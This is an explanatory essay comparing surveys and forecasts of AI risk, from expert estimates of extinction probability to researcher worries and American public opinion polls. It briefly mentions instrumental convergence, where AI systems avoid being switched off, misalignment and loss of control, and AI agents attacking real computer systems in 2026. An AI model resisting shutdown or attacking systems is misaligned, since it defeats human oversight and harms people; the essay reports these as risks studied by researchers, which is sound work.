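By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions were known, and the institute scored the forecasts. Specialists and superforecasters did about equally well overall, and both clearly beat educated members of the public. Both had underestimated progress in AI. The result removes the simplest reason for preferring the superforecasters' lower estimate, that they are better at forecasting. It doesn't show that the specialists' higher estimate is right, because skill at predicting events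 two or three years away may not extend to 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a follow-up project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about the risk. The worried group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find out where they differed, but neither moved far towards the other.

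Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts suggests why experts continue to disagree about catastrophic risk. Their opinions fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a tool people can control and the other as an agent they may not be able to control. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this. Learning about these ideas may make experts more worried, but those who are already worried also have more reason to learn about them.

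### People who work on the danger

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, surveyed the people due to attend. They asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" and published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

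The difference between this 25% and the 5% from 2023 does not show that experts became five times as worried, because the summit invited people who worked on existential risk, and few people do that if they think the risk is negligible. Researchers who worry about present-day harms, or who think very capable AI is far away, were unlikely to be there. Critics also said that participants had received essays arguing for particular priorities before the meeting. The organisers replied that many people had probably answered before reading the essays, but they had themselves warned that the sample leaned towards concern.

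The respondents also interpreted the question differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a real possibility, and perhaps not a bad one. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human values still shaped it. So two people who expected the same future could have given very different numbers.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a Harvard event answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range and their mean was 50.5%. The AI Impacts figures were lower. Slight changes in wording and the more than two years between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but much of it surely comes from who chooses to attend an event about AI and extinction.

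### The expert panel's forecasts for 2026

The most recent large survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. According to its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered catastrophes.

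In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. At today's population that is more than 800 million people. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause such a catastrophe under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert answered as follows:

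| Catastrophe caused by AI by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the experts' estimates, rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for the two later dates and by more than twelve for 2030. Experts who explained their answers mostly said that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, with some expecting smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first.

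The table does not give the panel's overall forecast. To get one, a forecaster has to weight each scenario by how likely it is. Someone who accepted the bottom row and thought slow and rapid progress were equally likely, with nothing in between, would get (0.5 × 2%) + (0.5 × 10%) = 6% by 2100. If they thought rapid progress was nearly certain, they would get nearly 10%. The medians also don't show how much the experts disagreed.

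The same experts thought smaller disasters much more likely. They gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happened, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

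Here superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts, and both were much more worried than the public. Superforecasters therefore don't always give low numbers. The wide gap between them and specialists in 2022 was in their estimates of extinction risk.

### A vote share reported as a probability

The panel's first report contained an error that affects how people weigh the scenarios. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. On average, the experts predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute then mistakenly announced the 23% as the experts' estimate of the probability of rapid progress.

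The share of votes a forecaster expects "rapid" to get is different from the chance they give it of winning. A forecaster who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" is also sure that 77% will not, so they give it almost no chance of winning the vote. Another forecaster who also predicts 23%, but is very unsure of it, might give it a higher chance.

One of the report's authors first defended the wording, saying the institute had asked about the panel's future vote because it could check the result and reward accurate answers. It could not do that with a vague question about progress. Critics kept objecting, and by early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report. The institute deserves credit for the correction, but anyone who had used the 23% to combine the two scenarios would have to redo the calculation.

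Critics also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a working day, and panellists had no slower option to choose. The author replied that "best match" covered slower progress too, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. That reply looks stronger now, because the 2025 slow scenario had humans still making almost all scientific breakthroughs in 2030, yet AI has already helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If other fields follow mathematics, the slow scenario will soon be out of date.

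### Who replies

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. AI Impacts replies that this response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size, and that a similar survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, published in 2025, got 4%. It adds that the invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It also says that about 95% of the people who answered any question reached the last page, so very few can have quit because a question about extinction annoyed them.

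The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. This is Grace's best evidence that the headline figure was not produced by people who were already very worried about AI.

This does not rule out a difference between people who answer surveys and people who don't. The known differences could bias the results in opposite directions. Women were about two thirds as likely to take part as the average researcher and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were also less likely to take part, but those who did gave higher estimates of the risk. Surveying AI researchers in particular may also bias the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review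 of forecasting methods, raises the concern that such surveys include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

Some critics suspect the organisers of bias, because AI Impacts has links to people who work on existential risk and its funders might prefer alarming results. Grace answers that money for such work has been easy to find, so the group has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money raised for the survey went to paying respondents to reduce bias. In 2022 the group sent invitations under different names and logos and saw no consistent effect on the number of replies, though Grace does not call this a careful experiment.

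AI Impacts published its questions and data, so anyone who suspects a trick can look for it. This openness is more convincing than an organisation's description of its own motives, which can't settle doubts about them.

### How much the wording matters

Small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. In the 2023 survey, respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is arguably just a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues could not fully explain the 69-year gap.

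The Forecasting Research Institute got very different estimates from American college graduates depending on how it asked the question. When it asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. It showed other graduates some examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

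Grace doubts that AI researchers who write 5% really mean "very unlikely". A person who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, which are hard to explain as clumsy ways of writing a tiny number. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who had not. Their figures should have been lower if reflection corrected this kind of error.

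That is a good reason to think researchers meant what they wrote, but not that they were right. If a few sentences about lightning can change an answer by a factor of 750,000, many people probably have no settled estimate until someone asks for one, and AI researchers may be only somewhat better off.

### Guesses that nobody can score

All these estimates rest on judgement, because there is no accepted way to calculate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe and no record of past cases to work from. Each year that humanity survives is consistent with both a forecast of 5% and one of 0.38%, so it does little to show which is more accurate.

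Forecasts about the pace of AI are easier to check, and experts have repeatedly underestimated it. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave AI an even chance of being able to solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as those with a Millennium Prize, within 27 years. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, and the proof came after three years. On a test of hard programming tasks, the median member of the expert panel predicted that the best AI would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that results published soon after the survey closed had already exceeded what most forecasters expected.

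This matters for the catastrophe figures because forecasters think faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely. The panel's estimates are at least five times as high if progress is rapid. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimates of the chance of extinction from AI when they assumed that transformative or human-level general AI would arrive by 2070. If they still reason the same way, they should now give higher figures than they did then. But experts who misjudged how fast AI would improve may also have overestimated or underestimated how dangerous fast improvement is.

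Grace still defends asking for guesses, because people already make them whenever they decide whether to regulate a technology, and many informed guesses are often better than one unstated guess. The panel also collects written reasons, which may be more useful than its numbers. A reader of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, suggested focusing on the points where experts disagree, since their predicted dates may not be accurate enough to be of much use.

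### What the numbers can support

The surveys are good evidence that many AI researchers take the possibility of a catastrophe seriously. In 2023, more than half of those who answered the broad question gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Bias in who replied would have to be very large for researchers in general to be indifferent, and the check on people who had barely thought about the subject makes such a bias less likely. Most respondents thought disaster unlikely and expected AI to do more good than harm, so the surveys are equally good evidence that there is no consensus that disaster is coming.

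These survey estimates are poor evidence for any particular probability. A government could not use them to choose between 0.4% and 5%, because question wording and the selection of respondents can alone produce a difference that large. Measuring a trend requires asking the same question of the same kind of people each time, as AI Impacts has done, rather than comparing one group's answer from 2022 with another group's from 2026.

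Some decisions may not depend on which figure is right. Even a 0.38% chance of extinction, applied to about 8.2 billion people, equals an average of some 31 million deaths. Sceptics can fairly reply that multiplying a guess by an enormous loss could justify almost any policy. The calculation is a reasonable argument for research and precautions that cost little by comparison. It is a much weaker argument for a ban on building advanced AI, because the lost benefits would also be large and the decision would depend on whether the risk is nearer 10% or one in a million.

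All of these surveys closed before the testing incidents became public in July 2026, and opinion may have shifted since. In 2023, about 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so the comparison only suggests a shift, and neither question measures how likely researchers think a catastrophe is.

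Researchers can think a catastrophe is likely without it being their main worry. Few name extinction when surveyed about what concerns them most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, 272 experts judged the probability and severity of 24 risks and could revise their answers over three rounds.

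## What researchers worry about most

The Delphi experts worked from a fixed list of risks. More than a year earlier, a team at University College London (UCL) had asked researchers to answer the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. In both studies, researchers spread their worries widely, and the ranking depended a good deal on how each team had divided up the risks.

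### One question, 51 categories

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, started from 43,325 AI papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. The papers had 165,226 authors. The team randomly selected 99,516 of them and emailed them an invitation and two reminders, without offering payment. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

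Of the 7,595 people who started the survey, 5,318 completed it, and the team analysed 4,260 of the completed surveys. The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started. Counting only those who finished gives 5.3%, about a third of the rate AI Impacts achieved by paying people.

More than three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or other research organisations, and 81% were men. They worked in 92 countries, though the survey was available only in English. UCL's sample was broader than AI Impacts' and included engineers who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

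The open question drew 3,718 answers. The team tried software that finds topics automatically, got little from it, and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of them and drew up 65 categories, or codes. After discussion the team settled on 51 codes and applied them to every answer, with up to three codes for an answer that raised several worries. These were the leading codes, with existential risk, in 16th place, added for comparison:

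| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

The top two concerns, "malicious use" and "misuse", are hard to tell apart. The survey team used "malicious use" for deliberate harm and "misuse" for incorrect or inappropriate use, but its sample answer for misuse describes a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds deliberate. Karanam, the survey's main coder, notes in the essay *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents said what kind of misuse they had in mind.

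Some respondents worried that other people take AI too seriously. One complained that the public either overhypes AI or treats it as evil, as if in a science-fiction film. Fear that progress would stall appeared in another 1.0% of answers, and the view that there was nothing to worry about appeared in 1.4%. Public misunderstanding ranked high among the concerns, which fits a broader finding in *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, that researchers tend to see the public as lacking knowledge.

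Respondents' worries also varied with what they expected from the technology. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, is inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk (5% versus 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% versus 10%).

### How the codes shape the headline

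The 3.4% for existential risk covers answers such as "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction". The team counted several related worries separately: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). With existential risk, these add up to 12.0%.

The shares for these five codes add up to 12.0%, but that total may count some answers more than once. If it doesn't, 12.0% of respondents expressed a worry of this kind. Each answer could have up to three codes, so the lowest possible figure is a third of that, or 4.0%. The true figure is probably near the top of this range, because all the published shares add up to about 137%, so the average answer had only about 1.4 codes.

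The shares for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, but O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them, because some answers mentioned more than one. If the codes for fears about advanced AI overlap to the same degree, their combined share falls from 12.0% to about 11%. That would put these fears slightly ahead of malicious use, the most common single code.

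The next table merges related codes for every worry, because merging them for only one would be unfair. The grouping is rough, and the sums are upper limits because of the double counting.

| Group | Codes combined | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| How people use AI | malicious use, misuse, overuse, uncritical use | 26.8% |
| Work and its rewards | jobs, inequality, deskilling, creativity | 14.2% |
| False or junk content | misinformation, manipulation, low-quality content, AI that passes for human | 12.5% |
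| Advanced AI and control | existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety, disempowerment | 12.0% |
| AI companies | power concentration, profit motive, tech companies | 9.2% |

In this grouping, concerns about how people use AI are still the most common by a wide margin, and fears about advanced AI are about as common as fears about false content. Many of the answers in the "advanced AI" row are not about extinction. One respondent worried about people using AI to make important decisions without knowing whether it is aligned with their interests, which could happen at a bank or a hospital. Another wrote only that AGI was the most interesting topic.

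Only 3% of researchers named extinction as their main worry in 2024, but the share mainly worried about where advanced AI is heading could be three times as high. Karanam writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group was worried about control or alignment, and acknowledges that subjective judgement affected how answers were coded. The paper gives no measure of how often two people would have coded the same answer the same way.

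The coding also splits worries about companies across several categories. Power concentration (3.9%), the profit motive (3.2%) and tech companies (2.1%) together could account for up to 9.2% of answers, more than misinformation alone. Some complaints about companies also appear under other headings. In the team's sample answer for malicious use, the respondent blames "profit-hungry corporations" along with criminals and armed forces, and specifically denies being worried about a rogue superintelligence.

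A question that allows only one answer also doesn't show how many people share a worry. Most of the same respondents agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. Only a quarter thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 77% of respondents picked misinformation from a list of possible harms, 65% picked the use of personal data without consent and 59% picked cybercrime. Only 8.8% had volunteered misinformation as their main worry. Ticking a box takes little effort, so the 77% probably includes many people who are only mildly concerned.

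O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The survey answers only partly support this. Someone worried about malicious use could be thinking of fraudulent emails, which fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account well, or of an engineered pandemic, which fits the catastrophic view. Most respondents did not specify which, so the biggest group in the survey could include people from both camps.

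The UCL team also takes a position in its paper, criticising the field of AI safety for putting speculative risks ahead of immediate ones and AI Impacts for asking researchers to forecast. That doesn't make its data wrong, and the full list of codes is available for anyone who wants to regroup them. The team warns that people who choose to answer such a survey are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

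### Twenty-four risks over five years

The Delphi study's organisers, most of them at MIT and the University of Queensland, sought specialists in what can go wrong with AI. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. The organisers invited some directly, asked those people to suggest colleagues, and let others nominate themselves. They recruited 272 experts, of whom 214 completed all three rounds.

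According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 24 risks came from an MIT database that combines 74 earlier lists. In September 2025 the experts rated the risks they knew about and could explain their ratings. In October, and again in November, they saw how the whole group had answered, read one another's anonymous comments and could change their ratings.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), to show how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

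| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misaligned AI or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems.

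The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic under business as usual. Five stayed above 10% with mitigations: the three in the table, plus environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

The table ranks risks by average severity, so a risk with a higher chance of catastrophe can rank lower. Suppose one risk has a 20% chance of catastrophe (level 5) and otherwise does minor harm (level 2). Its average is (0.2 × 5) + (0.8 × 2) = 2.6. Another has only a 5% chance of catastrophe, but a 50% chance of severe harm (level 4) and a 45% chance of substantial harm (level 3). Its average is 3.6, so it ranks higher. Something similar happened with misalignment, which missed the top five even though the experts gave it roughly a 17% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, a higher chance than they gave false information.

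### What the experts meant by catastrophic

These percentages are far higher than those in the surveys about extinction, mainly because the threshold is much lower. The Delphi organisers counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. They also counted comparable harms that are hard to measure, such as a worldwide loss of privacy or a permanent authoritarian takeover. An expert could therefore put the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation at 18% without expecting anyone to die. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030.

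The financial threshold is low enough that losses from ordinary crime could come close to it. The organisers first set it at $10 billion, then raised it after testers of the survey pointed out that some harms already cost more than that each year. They didn't raise the upper limit of the level below, which is still $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't fit into any level.

The percentages are means, not medians, and adding them together would not give the combined chance of a catastrophe. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they could only happen together, it would be 10%. The organisers did not ask about the combined chance, and they expect the risks to be linked.

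The results also depend on who took part. The experts specialised in AI risk, and the organisers accept that specialists tend to give higher estimates than skilled forecasters. The experts rated only the risks they knew best. Only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, so its place among the five stubborn risks depends on a small group. Almost four fifths of the panel came from Europe or North America.

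The mitigation scenario was deliberately vague, so one expert may have imagined voluntary audits and another strict licensing. The drop from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks shows that the experts thought precautions would help, but a government can't use it to choose which precautions to adopt.

Despite these limits, the study is good evidence of what this group prioritises. The same people think several very different things could go badly wrong soon. Their list includes concerns from both sides of the public argument, with inequality and power centralisation alongside AI-assisted weapons.

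### Who is exposed and who should act

The Delphi experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it. They judged AI users and people affected by other people's use of AI the most vulnerable, with median scores of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. One expert said that when a bank relies on biased software, both the bank and an applicant denied a loan because of it are exposed, but the applicant is worse off.

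The companies that supply computing power and data scored only 2 for vulnerability on most risks. The experts thought information, finance and national security were the most vulnerable industries.

Developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 or 5 for responsibility across nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Affected people scored only 2 or 3. Several experts argued that the best place to prevent harm is near its source, and one compared AI developers to social media platforms, which can do more about false stories than any single person who shares them.

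One participant disagreed, comparing general-purpose AI to a knife and arguing that if manufacturers were held responsible for every stabbing, they would make blunt knives. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for putting defences outside the model. The argument is more persuasive for chatbots that write emails than for agents, which can do harm that no user asked for.

Nine of the experts worked for leading AI companies and twelve for governments, so the panel was mostly assigning responsibility to other people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also uses a single rating for whether a group has a duty to act, whether it is able to act, and whether it helps to cause the harm. A court deciding who should pay compensation would care most about who helped to cause the harm, while a legislature might care more about who is able to act.

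The UCL respondents gave a similar answer. Although nearly a quarter of them worried most about how people use AI, two thirds thought that developers should be accountable for what their systems do in the world. These views are compatible, since researchers can blame criminals for fraud and still expect developers to make fraud harder to commit.

### Why a 5% chance of extinction may not come first

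The typical researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave extinction or similar disempowerment a 5% chance, while very few in the UCL survey named it as their main worry. These results are compatible. If 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% and were nearly certain that AI would spread misinformation, they might all name misinformation as their main worry. Their median estimate for extinction would still be 5%, even though none of them worried about it most.

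It is a little surprising that most researchers don't rank extinction far ahead of fake news among their worries. If they ranked strictly by expected deaths, even a 5% chance of extinction would come far ahead, so they must be using some other standard.

Timing is probably part of the reason. AI Impacts put no deadline on the most common version of its extinction question, whereas fraud and biased software are hurting people now. One Delphi expert chose unequal performance, misinformation and scams as top concerns because they were already happening and did not depend on "speculative breakthroughs". The expert's examples included biased software in courts and hospitals, and scammers who clone people's voices.

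Researchers may also trust their worries more than their numerical estimates. A researcher who has seen a colleague fall for a fake video knows that the problem is real, but may have given the 5% estimate only because a survey required a number. Many researchers also doubted that AGI was close. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of a leading AI association in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That survey predates the advances of 2026.

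The best evidence on whether concern about extinction displaces other worries comes from studies that asked the same people about both. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked about eleven worrying scenarios over the next 30 years, as well as extinction. At least a third of participants thought each scenario deserved substantial or extreme concern, so researchers as a group took extinction seriously and still worried about other things.

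Each expert in the Delphi study chose three top concerns from the full list. Experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). If they had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the most common concern received only about twice that share. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth for severity. Experts were evidently considering something besides the size of the harm, perhaps how often they saw it, though the organisers could not say what.

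The surveys' results must differ partly because different people answered them, but the question they were asked clearly has a large effect. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers a survey from 2024, the same year as UCL's. Its subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", while the UCL team wrote about normal technology after its own survey.

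Both the UCL and Delphi studies closed before AI agents attacked real targets in the summer of 2026. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July petition by employees of leading AI companies, now has 1,386 signatures. It warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it. The signatories are self-selected, and signing doesn't mean this is their greatest worry. But in 2024, researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were about five times as likely to name existential risk as those who did not. AI's progress since then has probably convinced some of the doubters that AGI is inevitable. If UCL repeated its question today, existential risk would probably rank higher than 16th.

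## What the public fears

Many Americans were worried about AI well before AI agents began attacking real computer systems. In November 2021, 37% told the non-partisan Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. By June 2026, 52% said this, and only 9% were more excited than concerned.

Pew's question measures general mood, so it doesn't show whether people are thinking of extinction or of chatbots doing their children's homework. Those who explain their worries in their own words most often mention human skills, false information and control of the technology. But when a pollster asks directly about human survival, most people say they are worried about that too.

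### Five years of the same question

The table shows the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Fieldwork | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
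| July–August 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Almost all of the national rise happened between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when ChatGPT was new, and the total has hardly moved since. The increase from 50% to 52% between the last two surveys could be chance. Their margins of error were 1.6 and 1.8 percentage points, which gives a margin of about 2.4 points for the difference (√(1.6² + 1.8²)).

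Although the total has been steady, since 2023 concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64, who have replaced young adults as the least concerned group. Results for a single age group are less precise than the total, but concern among young adults rose by eight points in each of the last two years, which is hard to attribute to chance. The share of young adults who were more excited than concerned fell from a quarter in 2021 to 11% in 2026.

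Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the exact questions and notes that the 2021 wording was slightly different. The 2021 question explained that AI programs learn tasks people typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. Pew had dropped this explanation by December 2022 and got almost the same result as the year before, so the new wording probably doesn't explain the jump in 2023.

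Pew surveys a standing panel that it recruits by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, so the sampling error can be estimated. In June 2025, 88% of the panel members it approached took part, but the response rate was only 3% after accounting for everyone who had declined to join or had left the panel. Pew weights the answers to match the population by age, education, party and other characteristics, but weighting can't fully correct for people who dislike surveys and also think differently about AI. That problem affects every round, so the trend is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

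Other pollsters have found young Americans turning against AI. Gallup (2026), which surveys Americans with Bentley University, reported that attitudes had cooled after improving for two years, most sharply among young adults. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults in the survey thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Among those aged 18 to 29, nearly half thought so.

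Unfamiliarity with AI doesn't explain the public's concern. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Yet in that February survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to affect society badly over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. The testing incidents don't explain the concern either, because Pew finished its June survey more than three weeks before OpenAI disclosed the first of them.

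### Jobs, skills and privacy

One likely fear is that AI will reduce the number of jobs. In June 2026, 71% of Americans told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%, level with middle-aged adults. Ipsos (2026), an international polling company, noted in its annual AI Monitor that American students about to enter an uncertain job market had jeered graduation speakers who promoted AI.

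However, the evidence is mixed on whether young people are especially worried about jobs. A CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,064 adults in May, a month before Pew's, found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses (CBS News, 2026). In both surveys, most people in every age group expected job losses. These were predictions, since employment was still rising that spring.

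People are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on their own lives. In February 2026, 40% of the 5,119 adults in a Pew Research Center survey expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% expected a positive one. For their own lives, the figures were 31% and 23%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports similar results from another 2026 survey, in which 42% expected AI's effect on the country over ten years to be negative and 17% expected it to be positive.

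People can use AI and still worry about it. In Pew's February survey, 49% of adults used chatbots. Thirty per cent of all adults (about six in ten users) said chatbots helped their productivity, while 5% said chatbots hurt it. A copywriter may well find that ChatGPT saves an hour a day and also fear that it will leave less work for copywriters.

Privacy worries people at least as much as jobs do. In the same survey, 71% thought AI would make their personal information less secure, compared with 3% who thought it would make it more secure. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 56% said it hurts job creation. Data centres have also raised environmental concerns. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, reports a 2025 poll in which 72% were at least somewhat concerned about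 AI's effect on the environment.

All these questions suggest a worry for people to agree with. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that also let people give their own reasons. In June 2025, Pew asked 5,023 adults to rate the risks and benefits of AI for society. 57% rated the risks as high or very high, and 25% rated the benefits that way. Pew then asked people for the main reason behind their rating and sorted the answers into categories. The second column of figures converts the shares to percentages of all adults.

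| Reason for rating the risks high | Of those who rated them high | Of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI erodes human abilities and connections | 27% | 15% |
| AI makes accurate information harder to find or recognise | 18% | 10% |
| People may not be able to control AI | 17% | 10% |
| People will use AI for crime and other bad purposes | 11% | 6% |

A typical answer in the biggest category came from a schoolteacher who feared that children would leave the difficult parts of learning to AI and never develop curiosity or critical thinking. This worry was also common when Pew asked about specific abilities. Half of respondents thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, while 5% thought it would make them better. For creative thinking, the figures were 53% and 16%. Younger adults were again more pessimistic, with 61% of those under 30 expecting AI to make people worse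 at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of those 65 and over.

The category about control covers more than the fear that AI will escape its makers. Pew illustrated it with an answer from a man who thought society would be too slow to regulate a fast-moving technology. Others in the category may have had the same worry, so the 17% is an upper limit on how many feared that AI would escape its makers.

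AI researchers ranked their worries differently from the public. In the University College London survey of 2024, researchers' most common worry was malicious use, and losing skills was well down the list. The public worried most about what AI would do to the ordinary people who use it. The two surveys sorted answers differently, and Pew analysed reasons only from people who had rated the risks high, so small differences between the results mean little. The difference in the top worry is still notable.

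### Human survival

In September 2026, two polls asked Americans directly whether AI might destroy humanity. They followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown on the 12th.

The first was a poll for the news site *Politico*. Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, as The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports. Their views on whether advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity were as follows:

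- 17% thought it was almost certain
- 20% saw a significant risk
- 26% saw a moderate risk
- 22% saw a very small risk or none, a figure that Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds.

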